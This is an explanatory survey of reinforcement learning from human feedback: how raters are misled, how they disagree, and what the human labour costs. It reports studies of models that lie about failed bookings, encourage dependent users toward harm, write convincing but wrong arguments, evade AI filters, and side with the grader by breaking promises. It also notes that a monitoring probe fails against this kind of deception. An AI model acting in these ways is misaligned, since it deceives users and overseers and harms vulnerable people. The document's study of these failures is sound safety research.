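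They also proved that these faults are hard to avoid. When events fully determine what the judge sees, a highest-scoring policy that isn't truly the best must show at least one of the two faults compared with a truly best policy that scores lower. This holds even with unlimited comparisons and a judge who weighs the evidence consistently. It also applies to direct preference optimisation.

Showing judges more would expose the hidden error message, but judges who expect evidence can also push the agent towards overjustification. A developer could instead leave the judge's view as it is and correct for it when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong behaviour. It found the best behaviour in three, once by luck.

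The fourth case shows a limit of the correction. A successful installation looked the same to the judge whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal how much the judge would have disliked the suppression. The correction also requires the developer to know what the judge believes about everything the judge cannot see. The researchers could specify these beliefs in the simulation, but real raters differ, and nobody knows exactly what each one assumes.

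### Mistakes that are harder to spot

A rater can have all the evidence but too little time to examine it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested raters in this position on a model's output before and after its training. In one task, the model answered questions about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. A rater with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which raters could run and test for up to ten minutes.

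The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters each. For the questions, they tried one reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and another fitted to judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest available tests. The table shows how much more often raters approved of the output after training, and how often they accepted a wrong answer as correct.

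| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the second reward model, raters misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

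The raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs. They also earned more for correct verdicts. The error rate rose for at least 71% of raters in each of the three set-ups, so a few easily misled raters don't explain the result.

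Wrong answers became harder to detect after training. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes defended one answer and then endorsed the other, which revealed the error. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

The trained model's programs were more tangled, so raters gave up reading them and relied on their own quick tests, all of which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program was accepted even though it passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

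The programming result should be interpreted with caution because the reward came from easy tests rather than human judgement. The researchers chose these tests because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs that way. A developer with thorough tests would use those instead. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. But developers turn to human judgement mainly when they have no reliable way to check correctness. Current models are also far more capable than the two in the study, though people now give them work that is harder to verify.

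Showing these raters more material wouldn't have helped, since they already had the passage or the program. The researchers tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's internal activity as input. It had detected bad programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. A detector that works on deception that was trained in deliberately may therefore miss the kind that ordinary training produces.

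### The failed booking

The next experiment combines a hidden failure with feedback from users instead of paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

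In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error that the user can't see. If the assistant mentions the error, the user tends to give a bad rating. The original model usually reported the problem. After training, it mostly did one of these instead:

- It told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- It cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.
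- It carried on as if it had never tried to book and asked for more details.

The false confirmation works only because the user rates the assistant before arriving at the airport. Delaying the rating until the day of travel should remove this incentive to lie. It might not prevent the second tactic, because a user whom the assistant has talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking failed.

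### Singling out vulnerable users

An agent usually knows little about the person rating it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves. Assistants with a memory may also receive a profile of the user with each request, which can change their answers without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile before a question written to suit that person and measured how often 14 models then agreed inappropriately. The rate rose for every model, by an average of seven percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

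Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot therapist on feedback from simulated users who discussed problems such as drug use or violent urges. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement to go ahead. The chatbot was given a description of each user, which suggested that those who rewarded encouragement depended on the therapist and believed whatever it said, while the others were more independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

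Even such a small group matters in training. Suppose each user gives 1 point for the advice they like and −1 for the other kind. An agent that gives everyone sensible advice averages 0.96 points, one that encourages everyone averages −0.96, and one that can tell the groups apart averages 1.00. A developer who watches the average would hardly notice an increase of 0.04. But in a conversation with a vulnerable user, switching to encouragement raises the score by 2 points, so the training signal there is just as strong as in any other conversation.

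Standard sycophancy and toxicity tests also missed the harm. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same on these tests as before. This makes sense, since the tests seldom contained the cues that set off the behaviour.

All the users in these experiments were language models instructed to give exploitable feedback. Williams and colleagues concede that this doesn't represent real users in every setting, and that one of their four settings, in which users enjoyed the harmful actions they had been unsure about, was unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter because only a small minority of users has to behave this way. Some people like having their views confirmed, and some rate a conversation before its effects are clear. Others can't see what the assistant did, or deliberately reward bad behaviour. They also cite Wen and colleagues' experiment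 as evidence that real people can be misled, and expect users to be easier to exploit than paid raters.

That makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how quickly it would operate in a real product. The simulated users gave consistent ratings, and their descriptions clearly separated the two groups. Real ratings are rare and erratic, and a vulnerable person may be harder to recognise. But the model still learned to target people when the researchers made the cues less explicit, and the harmful behaviour also emerged in the other settings when they trained larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

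### Safety data and AI filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the manipulation. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to stop the harmful advice, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those would have wrongly thought the model was safer.

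One likely reason is that the safety examples covered other situations. A model can learn from them to refuse a stranger's request for dangerous information, and learn from its ratings to encourage a dependent user. The two behaviours don't conflict as long as the model can distinguish the situations.

The other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

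In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations but led the model to talk users out of booking instead. A filter can easily recognise a lie about a booking, but a discouraging remark about the weather could be innocent advice. Users will also eventually discover the lie, so the filter removed the tactic they were most likely to catch.

The filter failed differently in the therapy setting. It removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Each was mild enough to pass the filter, but together they still taught the model what kind of behaviour earned better ratings. Deleting examples alone can't reverse that preference, because the ratings behind it stay the same.

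The model's reasoning was also an unreliable safeguard. When the researchers let the model reason privately before replying to a vulnerable user, it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for that person, although its training hadn't included writing such reasoning. People who monitor an agent by reading its reasoning could find these justifications persuasive too, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces a model's answer.

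### Siding with the grader

The agent could have learned each of the tricks above as a habit, without any notion of what was judging it. A more general strategy is to work out what the grader scores highly and produce that. The grader is whatever scores the output, such as a reward model or an automatic test.

This strategy is hard to detect from behaviour alone. A model that follows its developer's intentions acts the same way as one that follows the grader whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. Asking the model to choose between them doesn't establish which it follows, because it may recognise the question as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

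In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave. If the two copies then act differently, each doing what the grader rewards according to its documents, their beliefs about the grader must be influencing them.

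The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then discovers that it can't finish the task without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

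| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on whether it expected honesty to score well. The researchers found the same pattern when the model was pressured to falsify reports to a regulator. They also tested coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. There too, the model increasingly sided with the grader over the training run, while how it weighed users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against each other changed comparatively little, which suggests that it hadn't just become more obedient to everyone.

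The method also gave sensible results on models whose aims were known. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please on short programming tasks. Beliefs about the grader shifted one coding habit by 86 percentage points in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 points before that training.

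The o3 results don't describe the product that OpenAI released, and they cover only coding and a few tests of honesty. The invented grader also graded code automatically. The researchers note that a chat model trained on human feedback might be most sensitive to what scores well in conversation, but they didn't test this.

If a model does follow the grader, many of the usual remedies become less effective. Adding more varied training situations normally exposes a model that has learned the wrong goal, because that goal eventually leads to a bad score. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets a good score every time, so training has nothing to correct. Penalising it for a broken promise may only teach it that this grader checks promises. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for the tendency at intervals during training, because a finished model may behave well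 in safety tests for the same reason it does well in training.

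## Whose judgement the agent learns

An agent that does whatever its reward model scores highly takes on the tastes and mistakes of the people whose judgements trained that model. Those people often disagree, but a single reward model combines all their judgements into one score.

### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. In earlier work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, even the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Random choices between two answers would agree half the time, so these rates are only about 23 to 27 percentage points above chance.

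Experts with plenty of time agree no more often. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work, people compared work from their own occupation, spent over an hour on the average comparison, and agreed 71% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law (a kappa of 0.50) than on the arts (0.35).

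Agreement rates from different projects aren't strictly comparable. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality, and that the agreement rate also depends on how researchers count ties. Agreement can therefore fall as weaker systems catch up, even if raters are as careful as before.

### Carelessness, ambiguity and real differences

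Suppose a setter asks the household agent to put a cup "near" them, and it puts the cup a metre away. One rater marks this as a success and another as a mistake. One of them may have clicked the wrong button. The instruction may have been ambiguous, so that each rater imagined a different distance. Or they may want different things from a household robot. For example, only one of them may mind having to get up.

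Rechecking can catch the wrong click, and clearer instructions can settle what "near" means, but the two people will still want different things. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of how researchers model disagreement, distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. It also notes that causes of disagreement interact. For example, different social groups may read an ambiguous text differently.

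Much of the disagreement between raters reflects differing views rather than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets. Raters differed over how to organise a reply, what kind of reader it should suit and whether the assistant should have refused, and some choices were a matter of taste. Developers may still treat such cases as noise. The public version of the HelpSteer2 preference dataset leaves out the samples on which raters disagreed most.

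*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards only logically inconsistent labels and predicts a range of scores to represent the remaining disagreement. The range is meant for disagreement between people who would still rank the replies in the same order. It is harder to handle two people who would rank them in opposite orders.

Some of raters' answers may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is common, and that developers should find out whether raters have stable preferences before fitting a reward model to each rater. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *PRISM-X*, in which 530 people talked to four models side by side, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and also ranked the models. A person's highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one in only 68.8% of trials, although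 both judgements concerned the same conversations.

The same people's general preferences were much more stable. Two years earlier they had described how they wanted an AI model to behave, and 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. People can evidently have lasting views about how AI should behave and still be unreliable when judging particular replies.

### What one score does with a split

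Suppose 70% of raters always prefer reply A to reply B, and the other 30% always prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model fits a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It fits the same gap if every rater picks A seven times in ten. The reward model's scores therefore don't distinguish raters who want different things from raters who are all slightly unsure.

An agent trained on this reward with a weak KL penalty gives almost everyone A. If the two replies start out equally probable and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy gives A 70% of the time. At a weight of 0.25 it gives A 97% of the time, and at 0.1, more than 99.9% of the time.

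The stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still doesn't know who wants B. If people's preferences are fixed and the agent picks A at random 70% of the time, people get the reply they want in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, compared with 70% if the agent always gives A. The agent can satisfy everyone only if it can tell the two groups apart.

Asking the same person twice would show which case applies. Two different people agree 58% of the time in both cases, but someone asked twice would give the same answer every time if preferences are fixed, and only 58% of the time if everyone is unsure. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most comparisons to save money, and most episodes in DeepMind's house had a single rater, so neither dataset can distinguish the two cases well.

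The example also shows that agreement between raters doesn't limit a reward model's accuracy, although *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls its 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound. Two raters agree 58% of the time, but a model that always predicts A matches a rater's choice 70% of the time. The model does better because it always predicts the majority's choice, which also makes it useless to the minority.

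### When relevant context is hidden

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats such splits as one case of hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which criterion they applied.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented values, that the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to everyone else. Including it is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer without it, and comparisons don't record how much the information matters to each user. The reward model therefore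 scores the answer that includes it about 1.4 lower, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

With more than two replies, the majority doesn't always win either. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry method ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating another option. Suppose 100 raters have these preferences:

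| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | B | A |

The same 55% of raters prefer reply A to both B and C, so A's average chance of winning is 55%. B beats A 45% of the time and C 95% of the time, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, but it would have scored A highest if the data had never included C. What an agent learns can thus depend on which other replies raters saw.

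The 55 raters could get their way by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's average would then fall to 42.5%, and A would win. Paid raters have little reason to lie, but users who give feedback and have a stake in the outcome might.

The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give every option any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the learned order usually matches the order of average value. Ordinary inconsistency therefore does less damage than a lasting difference between groups. Still, no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone, however many it has. The researchers don't claim that the average is always the right target, because it favours the people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

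Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each reply. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters. They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, which combines judgements of helpfulness and harm, using pairs of replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into doing something harmful).

| Training data and score | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
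|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harm judgements, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution, which penalises replies that are good by one standard and terrible by another. Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself. The researchers scored existing replies and didn't train an agent. Anthropic had recorded which criterion each rater applied, so a developer could have trained two separate reward models on this data instead. The method is more useful when nobody recorded the criterion, or when raters interpreted the same instructions differently.

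### Longer and more confident replies

Conflicting judgements can also teach a reward model to rely on irrelevant cues. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up cues such as text format. This is probably because opposing tastes in content cancel out, so the model learns whatever superficial features the preferred replies still share.

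The best-documented example is length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, grouped replies of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group during training. On WebGPT, a set of human judgements of long answers, gains within groups made up only 2% of the total increase in reward. The rest came from longer answers, as the average length grew from 100 to 230 tokens. The share not due to length was 27% for general conversation and 53% for technical questions.

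The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. A preference for long answers among the judges may explain part of this result but not all of it, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers, which won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model lengthened its answers by adding detail.

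WebGPT's raters slightly preferred longer answers, choosing them 55.7% of the time. The reward model exaggerated this preference. Its scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. It learned little from most comparisons and made confident predictions mainly where length predicted the rater's choice.

None of the corrections that Singhal and colleagues tried worked on all three datasets:

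- **Balancing the data**, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, left the WebGPT reward model barely better than guessing. On technical questions, though, the trained model wrote shorter answers than before RLHF, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time.
- **Adding mismatched pairs**, in which the worse option was a good answer to a different question, cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 to 139 tokens with almost no loss of quality. DeepMind's swapped instructions work in a similar way.
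- **Penalising length directly** often stopped the reward from rising at all.

People still favoured longer replies in 2026. The data behind *PRISM-X* came from models that were told to stay under 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't sway people. Models trained on that data still gave longer first replies than the original model, at about 355 characters compared with 306. Each extra 100 characters in a reply multiplied the odds that a participant would pick it by 1.57.

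Confident wording is a more serious problem because it hides mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to sound either unsure or authoritative, then asked crowdworkers to look for factual errors in the answers using Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
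|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in answers written in a confident style, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their error rates are rough, but the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in the confident answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, so an agent trained on such ratings could easily learn to sound confident.

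Instructions to raters can have the opposite effect. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. One example is its reply that nobody can predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

### Who the raters are

InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their preferences also shaped the model, since they wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases. Customers supplied prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI picked those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The researchers don't claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

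Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited more widely for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. All the participants spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

The ranking of the models depended on who was rating and what they talked about. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven in Africa. Some of these regional differences may be chance, since random samples of 100 people also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversation, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

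Even the model that best suited the US sample as a whole would be participants' choice at most 45% of the time when its reply was shown with three others. In simulations where a small group chose a model for everyone, a choice by 100 white participants seemed to suit the whole US sample slightly better than a choice by 100 representative participants, but it left non-white participants worse off.

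*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies that expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, although most people were near the middle. The English replies of all 21 models tested leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The replies shown to participants were written to differ in values, so the survey probably overstates how much values affect everyday requests.

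### Recruiting more widely

A broader group of raters can still choose only among the replies they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want the assistant to draw on their faith, and others would want secular comfort. If the model writes four secular replies, a rater who wanted a religious one has to choose one of them anyway, and the reward model never learns that preference.

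When models wrote four replies independently, only 15% of the sets included a reply that expressed traditional values. Asking one model to write four replies with "diverse values" raised the share to 60%. Models fine-tuned on independently written replies hardly moved towards the chosen values, with win rates near chance, while those fine-tuned on the varied replies reached win rates of roughly 70 to 90%. An AI judge chose the preferred replies and graded the results, so the results show that varied replies make values easier to learn, but not that people liked the trained models.

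The team then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. By the team's count, Anthropic's 2022 data came from 115 people. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreements that one judgement per prompt would hide. A single reward model trained on all this data would still average over them.

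### Models for groups and individuals

Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can represent the preferences of different groups. This helps only if group membership predicts what people want. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another prefer reply A. Separate models trained hard on each group's judgements would both give A, as would a shared model. The wide variation within countries suggests that national models would often have this problem. Somebody also has to decide which groups get a model, and one group's model may affect people outside that group.

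Personal models avoid the need to define groups. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues used the original PRISM ratings to train a model that receives a short numerical code for each user. Each code is a weighted mixture of components that all users share, so the model can apply what it learns from one person to similar people. The training loss combines two versions of direct preference optimisation:

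loss = α × (loss with the user's own code) + (1 − α) × (loss with a generic code)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the training concentrates on individuals. The researchers compared this model with three others: one trained on everyone's pooled ratings, the original Llama model, and a version of Llama given a written description of the user.

| Model | Favourite after the first reply | Rating compared with the original |
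|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Original with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with personal codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people. Personal codes added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the two trained models didn't differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after a full conversation. Describing the user in the prompt made the results worse, largely because it shortened the replies.

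This is a weak test of what personal models could achieve. According to Zhang and colleagues, the median PRISM participant had made only 19 comparisons, and the candidate replies were too similar to reveal some major differences in values. The ratings were also two years old. Community Alignment should allow a better test because it has a median of 67 comparisons per person and more varied replies.

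Developers can't easily replace the real users in such tests with simulated ones. When GPT-4o played each participant, its overall ranking of the four models was fairly close to the participants' ranking. But it picked the individual participant's favourite only 32% of the time after holding its own conversations, and 40% after reading the participant's conversations. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

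Another option is to give both the raters and the reward model a written standard, so that it is no longer hidden context. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that stating the preference in writing improved AI-generated labels and helped avoid conflicting pairs. But what people say matters to them is an imperfect guide to their choices. In the original PRISM study, it correlated only weakly with how participants later judged replies. Written rules also can't resolve a conflict of values, although publishing them lets people see which side the developer took.

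### Whether personal models reinforce mistakes

The main objection to personalisation is that a model trained on one person's judgements can learn that person's errors. Suppose 10% of raters believe a medical myth and always prefer replies that repeat it. A shared reward model would still score accurate replies higher, but a personal one would score the myth higher for the people who believe it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related effect in their experiment with user profiles, described earlier, which involved no further training.

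Pooling judgements protects people only from mistakes that few raters make. If most raters miss errors in confident answers, as Hosking and colleagues found, the shared model has the same weakness. In *PRISM-X*, the two trained models together scored 0.5 points higher than the other two for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and 0.6 points higher for seeking a personal relationship with the user. Participants tended to rate replies higher when they showed more of either trait. The researchers didn't separate the personal model from the shared one in this analysis, so it doesn't show whether personal codes made the problem worse.

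One reply to the objection is that developers can personalise format, level of detail and matters of taste while applying the same factual standard to everyone. Many of the disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* are of this kind. The line between taste and fact is hard to draw in personal advice, where comfort that draws on someone's faith may suit them well but false reassurance about their health doesn't. The generic part of the *PRISM-X* loss doesn't separate the two either, since it pulls the model towards common judgements on both.

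Another reply is to give users more control. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74 out of 100 on average when it was based on their ratings or stated wishes, and at 53 when it relied on preferences inferred from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. Control lets people correct a model that has misjudged their tastes, but it doesn't help them correct false beliefs they don't know they have, and some may use it to ask for more agreement.

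## The human work, its price and its substitutes

Recruiting more widely and training personal models both require more judgements from people. Developers rarely publish what they pay for this work, so outsiders have to estimate the cost from the amount of data, the wages workers report and a few contract figures.

### An estimate for the household agent

Raters marked 364,690 episodes for DeepMind's agent. If each episode lasted the full five minutes, that is about 30,400 hours of interaction. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that an average of 1.2 raters marked each episode, so watching at normal speed would have taken them about 36,500 hours in total. The real figure is probably lower because the interface let raters skim.

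The best-documented wage comparison is with Google's chatbot raters. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reposted an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former raters at the contractor GlobalLogic. They reported starting wages of $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", who include people with specialist knowledge. The table applies these 2025 wages to DeepMind's 2022 data as an illustration and does not show what DeepMind paid.

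| Work | Hours | At $16 an hour | At $21 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent instructions | 30,400 | $486,000 | $638,000 |
| A second player, if every episode had one | 30,400 | $486,000 | $638,000 |
| Marking the recordings at normal speed | 36,500 | $584,000 | $766,000 |

The total is about $1.1 million at the lower wage if no episode had a second player, and $2.0 million at the higher wage if every episode did. At any given wage, the actual cost lies between the totals for those two cases, since some episodes had a human solver or a co-pilot and others had only a setter and the agent. If raters skimmed at double speed, the marking would cost half as much.

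Each mark costs 11 to 15 cents. Producing the episodes costs somewhat less than marking them if none had a second player, and about two thirds more if all of them did. DeepMind also used the recordings to replay setters during training, so not all of the production cost should be attributed to the marks. The estimate excludes the cost of writing instructions, training raters and checking their work, the live tests, and the roughly 26,000 hours of recorded two-person play that taught the first agent by imitation.

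### Why the bill comes back

A reward model is reliable only near the behaviour it was trained on, so a developer needs to collect new human judgements when the agent has changed a lot. DeepMind's second round of tower-building, for example, used a new, larger set of judged episodes.

Lambert explains that every family of language models has its own habits of writing, so comparisons between one model's replies are less useful for training another. For its Llama 2 chat models of 2023, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic had used a year earlier. It gathered them in weekly batches over 14 stages and retrained the reward model as the chat model improved, because the reward model would otherwise have become less accurate on the newer replies.

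Old comparisons keep some of their value. The dataset that worked best for Bai and colleagues mixed early comparisons with later ones. But anyone who wants to keep improving an agent should budget for new judgements as a running cost.

### What a chat comparison costs

Lambert puts the cost of collecting preference data at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and describes a six-week contract for about $500,000 as a smaller one. A developer signing such contracts back to back would spend a little over $4 million a year.

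At the reported wages, a single comparison costs roughly $2.67 (ten minutes at $16 an hour) to $5.25 (15 minutes at $21 an hour). If all of the $500,000 went on wages, it would buy about 95,000 to 187,000 comparisons. The real number would be lower for tasks of that length, because the money also has to cover recruiting, training and checking the raters, as well as the supplier's profit.

Some of the data is also useless. In the first weeks of a contract, the developer and supplier are still working out what the instructions mean, so the developer expects to throw away more of the early batches. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions on data that was never used in a final model. Suppliers schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a team that isn't ready can't simply pause, and may pay for judgements of a model it has already lost confidence in. Suppliers also tend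 to put large or famous customers first, and some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

Specialists cost more than generalists, and suppliers now recruit many of them. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reports that Mercor pays doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train AI. It also cites reports that OpenAI was working with Juilliard music students and former investment bankers. Expert comparisons can also take much longer. Those in *GDPval* averaged over an hour. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, each would have cost more than $100, at least 19 times as much as a super rater's 15 minutes.

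### What the work is like

Several raters told Bansal about pressure that probably made their judgements worse. One at first had 30 minutes per task, but later had only 15 to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, and she began to doubt the quality of her work. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was told at the start that quality mattered more than quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

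Raters also had to judge subjects they didn't understand. Google's contractors had been able to skip prompts outside their expertise, but a December 2024 guideline required them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Jackson-Artis, a writer, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. A super rater on the west coast had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he said he had no knowledge of either.

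When two raters disagreed, they met to settle on an answer. One worker said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their rating. The data then shows two people in agreement, so the developer can't tell that the question was hard or that people wanted different things.

Some of the material is distressing. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, took a job as a "writing analyst" that turned out to involve flagging violent and sexual content. At first she saw it occasionally, but later it was all she worked on. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. She described anxiety and panic attacks, and said her employer offered no mental health support.

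The jobs are insecure as well. GlobalLogic began with 25 super raters in 2023 and expanded the group to almost 2,000. Rolling layoffs then cut the total, including generalist raters, to roughly 1,500 by September 2025. Slashdot, summarising a Wired report, adds that one round removed 200 people, and that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train an automatic rater that would replace them.

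Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters, and that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google's description is right, these ratings didn't train a reward model directly, though people whose ratings do train reward models perform much the same task. Ten interviews are also too few to show how common each complaint is.

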